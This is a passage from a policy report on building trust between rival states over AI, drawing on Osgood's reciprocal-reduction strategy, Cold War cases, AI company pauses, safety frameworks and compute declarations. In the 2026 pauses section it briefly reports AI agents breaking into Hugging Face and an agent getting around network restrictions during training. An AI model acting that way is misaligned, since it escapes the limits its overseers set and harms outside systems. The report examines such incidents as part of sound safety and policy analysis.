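new trust = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the analyst expected the more telling gesture and it never came, their trust should fall from 30% to about 10%. A second such gesture would raise trust from 63% to about 87%, but only if a rival that faked the first is no more likely than before to fake the second. A rival that has set out to deceive will probably fake both, so the real gain is smaller.

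A costly signal is a gesture that a trustworthy state is much more likely to make than an untrustworthy one. A burden that falls equally on both doesn't create this difference, because it will deter both. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) shows that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

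In Kydd's model, two states meet twice and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses a version in which any state gets −1 if it is exploited and 0 if both refuse to cooperate. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while for a hostile state these two payoffs are swapped. The issue in the first meeting is α times as important as the issue in the second, so the first meeting's payoffs are α times as large.

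A hostile state that cooperates at the first meeting gives up α. In return, it gets a chance to exploit a benign partner later, worth 2t on average, where t is the level of trust. It won't pretend to be benign if α is greater than 2t. When trust is below 50%, a benign state that cooperates at the first meeting loses α(1 − 2t) on average and gains a chance of lasting cooperation worth 2t. It will take the risk if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

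At 30% trust, an opening step works as a signal if it matters between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the issue that follows. At 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25, which leaves the initiator much less room for error. This supports Osgood's advice to start small when distrust is deep, but a step can also be too small to persuade anyone.

People are harder to reassure than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. Players were told only the odds that their partner was benign. When the opening stakes were a fifth of the later ones, fewer than 60% of cooperative opening moves came from benign players. When the opening stakes were twice the later ones, nearly 85% did, but far fewer benign players cooperated. Pairs of benign players did best at stakes in between. Even at those stakes, if the odds of a benign partner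 were only one in three, these pairs failed to cooperate in 60% to 80% of cases.

Governments have more experience than students and can talk privately, but they have much more to lose. Another difficulty, which Bidgood cites from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, is that the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes, and GRIT does not guarantee that a rival who was honest about small things will be honest about large ones.

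### Kennedy's test suspension, June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington calling for reduced tensions. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there.

The next day Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's UN delegation. On 20 June, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), the Soviet Union suddenly agreed to the hotline. Khrushchev also announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and the two governments concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty that summer. After Kennedy's death, they made further reciprocal moves, including withdrawing about 20,000 Soviet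 and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies.

Sociologist Amitai Etzioni's 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment* treated these events as a trial of a strategy much like Osgood's. He thought it had worked almost too well, because the Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected more and more strongly, an election year was near, and the administration feared that public hopes were rising too high. By autumn the exchange had stalled.

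It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, along with a record that a man in Ann Arbor had sent a copy, but this doesn't prove that Kennedy read it. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

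The order of events also makes the speech look more powerful than it was. The United States had proposed the hotline in 1962, and both leaders had been looking for ways to improve relations since the missile crisis. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional moves that followed the crisis. They also point out that Kennedy's language resembled GRIT, but the test suspension was conditional. The concessions were modest, too, since the treaty allowed both countries to keep testing underground. The case is decent evidence that a public first step can end a stalemate between governments that already want to end it, but much weaker evidence that it can change the mind of a government that doesn't.

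### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's procedure. He announced the moratorium, kept to it and continued it when the United States didn't match it. But American officials argued that the Soviet Union could easily pause because it had just finished a burst of tests, and that they couldn't be sure of detecting small explosions. If they were right, a hostile Soviet government could have undertaken the moratorium almost as easily as a friendly government. The officials also wanted to test, both to check existing weapons and to develop new ones, which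 would have made it harder to match the moratorium even if they had trusted Gorbachev completely.

Khrushchev had met similar disbelief. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration concluded that economic weakness had forced the cuts on him and that they hardly mattered in a nuclear age. Khrushchev made this easier to believe by boasting about missiles and promising that communism would bury capitalism. After he fell from power, Soviet force levels rose again.

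If a rival's leader doesn't match a government's first move, someone else in that country may. In 1985, Reagan responded to a Soviet moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons with an American test. The following year, Congress cut off funding for such tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. Congress kept this restriction in some form until 1995.

The nuclear testing moratorium also worked better the second time. Gorbachev announced a new one in October 1991, and a year later Congress passed a law that restricted American tests and set a date for ending them. Britain, which used the American test site, stopped as well. China and France kept testing until 1996, when all five nuclear powers signed a comprehensive test ban. The 1991 moratorium was much like the one in 1985, but the end of the Cold War had removed some of the American reasons for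 testing.

### The Bush and Gorbachev initiatives, autumn 1991

By then Gorbachev had made the most successful first move of the Cold War. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed these forces, so a government planning one would have badly weakened its own plan by giving them up. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the cuts, if carried out, would in practice remove the threat of such an attack. NATO later dropped a planned nuclear missile and agreed to negotiate limits on aircraft, which it had previously refused to discuss. Soviet conservatives thought NATO had given far too little in return, and many who blamed Gorbachev for the loss of Eastern Europe supported the coup against him in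 August 1991.

The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and its short-range nuclear weapons were scattered across several republics. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all of its short-range nuclear weapons, dismantling more than 3,000 warheads and storing more than 1,000. He also took bombers off alert. Bush suggested that Gorbachev do the same but didn't make it a condition. As commander-in-chief, Bush didn't need a Senate vote.

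Gorbachev went further eight days later. He promised to withdraw short-range weapons to central bases and took about 500 long-range missiles off alert. Bunn and Holloway expected the withdrawal to cover more than 10,000 weapons. Negotiating a treaty on the same scale would probably have taken years.

Neither government could check what the other did with its warheads, because the two announcements contained no procedure for counting them before or after their removal, or for watching their destruction. In 1998 Bunn and Holloway reported that talks on dismantling had still produced no comprehensive agreement on accounting for the warheads or the nuclear material inside them. They thought this gap might make such initiatives harder to defend politically in future. Outsiders have had to rely on what each government reports about its own stock.

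The initiatives worked without verification partly because both leaders feared that the Soviet weapons would slip out of central control. Each wanted to prevent this whatever he believed about the other's intentions, and either could have reversed his first steps. A state considering a similar exchange on AI should ask whether it and its rival share an equally urgent fear.

### Whether to ask for something in return

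Osgood advised against demanding a response, but most successful first moves in Bunn and Holloway's history did demand one. Demanding a response protects a leader from critics at home who would complain that the country gave something away for nothing. It also gets the rival's attention and reduces uncertainty about what the rival will do. The two major exceptions, Gorbachev's troop cuts and Bush's withdrawal, came when relations had already improved.

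The psychologist Svenn Lindskold found the opposite in the laboratory. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After ten rounds, some participants received a note promising cooperation, others received one promising it only if they cooperated too, and the rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the simulated partner always cooperated.

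Going first was also less risky than it looks. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) tested 96 people against a simulated player that announced conciliatory moves, carried them out and sometimes retaliated when exploited. Participants cooperated more than a control group, even when they chose second and could have exploited a partner that had already committed.

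These experiments can't settle what a president should do, because the participants had no legislature or allies to satisfy and the worst outcome was losing points in a game. But the historical record may understate how well unconditional steps work, because leaders who fear their critics seldom try them. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if an unconditional offer is more persuasive but does a leader more political harm at home.

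Statistical evidence favours persisting with friendly moves. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) studied how the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another. Bunn and Holloway draw on this work to argue that GRIT has been much more effective than tit-for-tat. Government departments tend to continue what they were already doing, so one friendly act without a request for a response seems too little to shift them. A series of steps with an explicit invitation to respond has a better chance. Statistical studies of this kind can find that friendly acts by one state tend to follow friendly acts by another, but they cannot as easily rule out that both states were responding to something else.

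### Pauses and pledges by AI companies in 2026

The leading American developers slowed down in 2026, mainly because of their own accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

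OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions during training. It halted other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

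Foreign governments could learn something from these pauses about how seriously the companies take accidents, but much less about intentions toward other countries. A developer that can't control its agents has reason to stop whether it is peaceful or not, because the agents endanger the developer too. A two-week pause also takes up only about 4% of a year. The September pause was a bigger sacrifice, since it delayed a product and had no end date. But OpenAI tied the end of the pause to its own safeguards and offered nothing to China in exchange for restraint. Companies can also go back on a promise to pause, and Anthropic had dropped one from its safety framework in February.

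Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closer to Osgood's procedure with his September call for a slowdown. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that step.

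An embedded evaluator would be a fairly credible signal, because a company hiding a dangerous project would have more to fear from an outsider with access to its unreleased models than an honest company would. How much more depends on the evaluator's access and on whether it can publish without the company's permission. Altman matched a promise, so the evidence would come from carrying it out. The two competitors are also both American, so the match doesn't show whether Beijing would trust an American evaluator.

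Neither the United States nor China took up the call to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. China, meanwhile, was building up its own chip industry.

### What the leaders agreed on human control

Trump and Xi Jinping reached one understanding on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

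Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in more than one way. He first said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He also said that "no major military operation" would begin without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An AI system that selected a single target by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Without a written text, neither government can show which version the other accepted.

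Xi's statement with President Biden in Lima in November 2024 was narrower and firmer. Both leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later quote the other's words back to it. The statement still had no means of verification, and it probably required neither side to give up much, since neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision.

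A serious limit on military AI in general would require a larger sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Keeping a person involved could slow those decisions, and American ones too. But outsiders can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it, so a government that didn't intend to keep a person involved could promise to do so almost as easily as one that did.

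Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Washington may see this as protecting its lead, and Osgood never asked an initiator to give up its defences. But a Chinese analyst has to weigh the restrictions together with the promise. In the earlier example, trust starts at 30%, and 80% of trustworthy rivals and 70% of untrustworthy ones would make the promise. If 50% of trustworthy rivals and 80% of untrustworthy ones would impose the restrictions, trust falls to about 23%, lower than before the meeting. The percentages are invented, but a promise that untrustworthy rivals would make almost as often as trustworthy ones can't offset much.

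| Step in 2026 | Cost to a developer or state bent on racing | Matched at home | Matched across the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Small | In part: Anthropic also paused some training, after problems of its own | No public match |
| OpenAI's September pause | Substantial while it lasts | No comparable halt announced that month | No public match |
| Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators | Potentially high, if evaluators have full access | Yes, by a promise from OpenAI | No public match |
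| Understanding on human control of military AI | Low, because nobody can check it | Does not apply | Yes, by Bessent's account |

The step that spread across the border was the least demanding on the list, and the more demanding ones stayed within one country. A company could change that by inviting a response, which the pauses did not do. It might announce that it will postpone a particular training run by 60 days from a fixed date, let an outside evaluator confirm the delay, and invite Chinese developers to take any comparable step. It would promise a longer delay only if one of them did. The response needn't come from the Chinese government, just as the American response on anti-satellite tests came from Congress rather than Reagan. However, a Chinese company would probably need its government's permission, and American competitors could use the 60 days to catch up.

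An easier improvement would be for Trump and Xi to each publish the same sentence on human control at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December. That would make the understanding at least as firm as the 2024 one, though no easier to verify.

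## Publishing safety frameworks and test results

A developer that wants rivals to match its restraint has to publish information about it. The leading American companies already publish two kinds of document that could serve this purpose. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card reports on one model. Developers wrote both mainly for regulators, customers and critics at home, so a foreign government has to work out for itself what they show about a rival.

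### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authority. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces, and officials worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use one. In a secret order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy required these locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces.

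Six months later, in December 1962, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the purpose of the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but left out the engineering. American officials wanted Moscow to consider the same precaution, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

Soviet engineers could learn from the speech that a coded lock was worth having without learning how an American warhead worked. The locks also had little effect on how many targets the United States could hit, so describing them gave up almost no military advantage. And they addressed a Soviet fear that West Germany might gain control of nuclear weapons.

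The Soviet government couldn't check any of this. It could also have read too much into the speech, since American missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War. Soviet weapons later had comparable devices, but it is hard to say how much the speech influenced this.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s with later cases involving China, Pakistan and Russia, and attributes the difference to the technology's complexity. The idea behind an early permissive action link (PAL) was simple enough to explain in a speech. Later locks were built deep into the weapon, so explaining them would have meant discussing its design. Helping another country with these locks depends on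 practical knowledge that engineers pass on in person and on trust that scientists build over years of contact. American and Russian laboratories had built some of that trust by the mid-1990s. Chinese specialists also asked about PALs in the 1990s, but Washington refused to help.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL case to AI. It warns that technical help with safety might also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects. A published safety framework is one such protocol, but a system card reveals more because it includes test results that measure what a model can do.

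### What the current documents contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four capability thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
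- AI systems have enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a much higher risk of a later catastrophe.
- AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or greatly speed it up, in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power.

For the last threshold, Anthropic currently tests only research on AI itself. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a factor of 3 a year, yearly progress would rise from a factor of 9 to a factor of 81.

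Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing test results, safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. The report covers every publicly released model and some that the company uses only internally. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

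That deadline could reduce the hidden progress that weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the safe pace is half the top speed, cutting the lag from six months to 30 days reduces a cheating firm's gain from three months of full-speed work to 15 days. But Anthropic's 30 days start only when the company decides a model crosses the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might resist human control.

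In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework much closer to the American ones. A Chinese standards committee has issued a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025.

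| Document | How it identifies danger | What should happen then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Four capability thresholds | The developer makes a strong case that its safeguards are enough |
| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical levels in three fields | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A capability level for each risk | Stronger security and limits on release |
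| Chinese industry commitments | No thresholds | Signatories test for dangers, maintain safety teams and disclose more |
| Shanghai and Concordia framework | Yellow and red lines for each risk | Yellow: tighter controls. Red: suspend development or release |
| Chinese national framework | Categories and grades of risk | Developers, users and regulators follow its guidance |

In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory also tested Chinese and American models against the same yellow and red lines, which it had set itself. It reported that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. These published results are more useful to a foreign reader than the industry commitments, which set no line that a model could be shown to cross.

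### What a rival can learn from them

A foreign analyst can learn from these documents which dangers a developer looks for, roughly what its released models can do, and which outsiders have examined them. Shoker and colleagues point out that a system card can provide this information without giving outsiders access to the model or revealing the research details they would need to copy it.

It is harder to find out how much more the model could do. Testers can miss an ability that someone else would bring out. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. One was best-of-N, in which testers let the model try many times and keep the best attempt. The company's log of policy changes includes this admission, along with its judgment that there was a low risk the tests had substantially understated the model's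 abilities (Anthropic, 2026).

A system card that reports only a model's success rate on single attempts can make the model look much less dangerous than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent and an attacker can recognise a success, 50 attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success. An analyst should therefore treat most results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, unless the developer explains how hard the testers tried.

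A system card may also describe a version of the model that outsiders can't use. Reporting on a workshop in 2023, Shoker and colleagues noted that cards often covered the base model, while the public got a version with further safety training, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. Adversaries also had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what their base models could do. The workshop recommended pairing the cards with joint testing.

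The documents contain even less information about military use. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern what criminals, terrorists and other outside groups might do with a model. China's defence ministry would be more interested in what the American armed forces can do with it. The companies' system cards don't normally cover that, and a card for the public version needn't describe the safeguards on a version supplied to a government.

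Shoker and colleagues suggest that cards for models used in defence should cover how people and machines work together, including the risk that operators rely too much on the model. Their example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described it as a lethal autonomous weapon that had been used in combat, and experts disagreed about what it had done. A published account of how its operators were supposed to control it might have helped outsiders interpret the event.

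### Which parts the law requires

The companies' frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

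The European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. This requirement is less useful to a foreign government because much of the documentation goes to the EU's AI Office, and the law excludes systems used only for military purposes. China requires providers of many public AI services to file security assessments with regulators before launch, but it doesn't require them to publish a framework for frontier risks. All three Chinese documents in the table are non-binding.

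These laws make false claims riskier, so an American developer's published framework is now somewhat more credible than a press release. But they do little to keep the framework from changing. Under California's law, a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A rival can count on learning of the change, though perhaps a month late. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a foreign reader has to check which of its promises a court could enforce.

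### Writing a framework that reassures a rival

A developer could make its documents much more useful to foreign readers without revealing more about its algorithms. It could start by keeping its thresholds fixed for a while. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of AI progress, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Both changes may have been improvements, but an analyst comparing a March report with a June one can't easily tell whether the model or the definition has changed.

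Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the automated-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out increasingly required subjective judgement. As a compromise, developers could keep a small set of tests fixed for two years and add new ones alongside them. If a definition has to change, they could report results under both the old and new definitions for a year.

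| Part of the document | Wording that tells a rival little | Wording that a rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Significant cyber capability" | A named set of tasks and a pass mark, fixed until a stated date |
| Result | "Below our threshold" | The date, the version tested, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on |
| Outside testing | "Independent experts reviewed the model" | The testers' names, their funding, what they could see and where they published |
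| Redactions | A missing chapter | A marked gap with the reason for it |
| Changes | A new version on the website | 90 days' notice before any weakening, with the old text beside the new |

The number of attempts matters because a model that fails all 20 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3%. A developer can publish the number of attempts without revealing the test questions.

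Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a good start. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or matters of national security. But Anthropic requires a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits so much that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions, though the company's board-like trust can request one at other times. A company that wanted to reassure foreigners would make outside review routine. It might also include a reviewer from a third country, since a Chinese official may not regard an American reviewer as independent.

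A framework can help most directly with a secrecy spiral by committing a developer to disclose its redactions. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in a public Risk Report, usually with a brief reason, and an outside reviewer judges whether the reasons are sound. Flerov had to guess why American physics papers had disappeared. A redaction labelled "export controls" or "could help an attacker" still hides the facts, but the reader doesn't have to wonder whether the whole field has stopped publishing.

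Anthropic's rule on changes to the policy itself is weaker. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival might get no warning. A long notice period before any weakening of the policy would give others time to object, or to offer something in return for keeping the old rule. Shoker and colleagues also suggest that authors write for policymakers and put the documents where policymakers will find them. Here, that means including a short summary in Chinese as well as English.

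### When a company withdraws its promise

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

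Anthropic explained that one developer can't control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but a foreign government learns little from that, because every developer has the same freedom.

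The episode should make rivals trust any company's unconditional promise less. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, yet the promise lasted less than two and a half years. The earlier policy had always allowed for revision, so careful readers had some warning. Publishing the framework still helped, because foreign governments learned of the retreat when it happened and could read the reasons. If the company had kept its policy private, they might have still believed in a commitment that no longer existed, or assumed there had never been one.

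Anthropic replaced the old pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. One applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

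This makes the company's restraint depend on how much it knows about its rivals. If a Chinese laboratory hides its progress, Anthropic is less likely to have clear evidence that it is ahead, and the commitment may never apply. If a laboratory were well behind and showed this convincingly, an American delay would be more likely. That gives weaker competitors a reason to disclose their position, to weigh against the usual reasons for hiding it. The incentive is modest, because Anthropic could end the delay once it lost its lead, and the commitment doesn't bind OpenAI or Google. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds.

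In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect their weights against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats, so if Chinese and American developers ever accepted common rules with credible enforcement, each could justify somewhat less protection against the other. Until then, a developer that follows this advice will become more secretive as its models improve, even if it has no hostile purpose. Publishing the rule in advance at least gives foreign readers an innocent explanation for the secrecy.

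### When a safety report advertises a weapon

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In the April 2025 framework, that level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios also reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

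An American reader could see this as a company reporting a danger and restricting access to it. A Chinese official could see that an American company had a tool that might break into Chinese power grids and ministries, and that Washington might be able to use it. The official can't tell from the rating which interpretation is right. An unwelcome admission is usually presumed honest, but that presumption is weaker here because the rating may help the company commercially by showing that its model is powerful.

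OpenAI could have tried to keep the rating secret, but it began releasing the model two days later, according to AFP (2026) in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, and foreign experts could then test whatever they could reach. If Beijing had later discovered that the company had hidden a known danger, it would have had grounds to suspect that the company was hiding more. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), so foreign governments had more than three weeks to prepare for the announcement. This was a fairly gentle way to learn of a rival's advance compared with the surprise of Sputnik.

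It would be better to publish the rating together with something that a government planning an attack would be reluctant to give up. A developer could use the model to find flaws in widely used software and report them to its maintainers, including those whose users are mostly Chinese. Once engineers repair a flaw, American intelligence agencies can't exploit it either. A state that wanted the model for attack would lose part of what made it valuable, so the reports would be a costly signal, unlike the rating. The agencies might well object, and the developer would need to keep criminals from learning of the flaws before engineers repaired them.

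The US government could also publicly rule out some uses of such a model, such as attacks on hospitals or on the systems that control nuclear weapons. A company can't make that promise for its government, and the promise would be hard to check. But without it, foreign readers who see the model's danger rating are left to assume the most alarming use.

### Whether any government has changed its estimate

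There is no well-documented case of a government lowering its estimate of the threat from a rival because of a safety framework or system card. Intelligence assessments that might show one are secret, and safety frameworks and system cards are recent. The effect of the PAL speech on Soviet thinking is still uncertain after more than sixty years.

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union found the companies' safety frameworks useful as a model for their laws. Chinese experts have adopted similar ideas, such as thresholds tied to particular capabilities. This makes it easier for American and Chinese specialists to discuss the same risks, but it doesn't show that either government trusts the other more.

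In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models itself. The models' weights were open, so the center didn't have to rely on the company's account. Officials are likely to prefer their own measurements wherever they can get them. If so, published results would matter most for closed models, which foreign governments can test only through a public service, and for internal models, which they can't test at all.

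Stronger evidence would be an official assessment that cites a rival's published results, or a government that drops a planned countermeasure and gives such a document as a reason. Researchers could also ask former officials and experts in both countries to estimate a rival's capabilities before and after reading a system card. If the most extreme estimates became less common, the card would have worked as a confidence-building measure, even if the average estimate hardly changed.

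## Declaring compute and training runs

A declaration is a statement of facts about one's own activity, given to a rival or the public on a set form or schedule. A foreign government could use one to learn what a developer is training now. System cards don't provide this information because they come out with finished models. For AI, the most useful facts to declare are probably about computing power, because a developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model and has to arrange for the chips and their electricity well in advance.

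*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations of who owns AI data centres from declarations of how a developer produced a particular model or output. Ownership declarations are less useful to a competitor. An enemy could in theory use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the paper points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

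### What a full declaration would contain

The table fills in a detailed form for an invented training run.

| Field | Entry | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A private company renting chips from a cloud provider | See who controls the work, and avoid counting the same chips under both owner and renter |
| Site | One campus, named by province or state | Match the form to a building it has already seen |
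| Chip count | 100,000 of a named type | Work out the highest possible speed |
| Power | 140 megawatts | Check the chip count |
| Planned compute | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Judge the scale of the model |
| Start date | 1 March, for about 16 days | Estimate when a new model could appear |
| Purpose | A general-purpose commercial model | Little, unless later events contradict it |
| Tests planned | Cyberattack and biological weapons, before release, by the company and a national institute | Ask afterwards whether the tests took place |

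Several of these entries have to agree with one another, which makes it harder to file a false form. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. A company that declared the same chips and the same compute but said the run would last 90 days would have to explain what the chips would be doing for about five-sixths of that time.

The purpose field is the weakest because a developer can write whatever it likes there and may later sell a commercial model to military customers. The list of planned tests is only a promise, but a rival can compare it with the system card when the model is released.

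### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the model. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should count only these active parameters.

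Training a model with 3 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes roughly 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish in 1.35 million seconds, or about 16 days.

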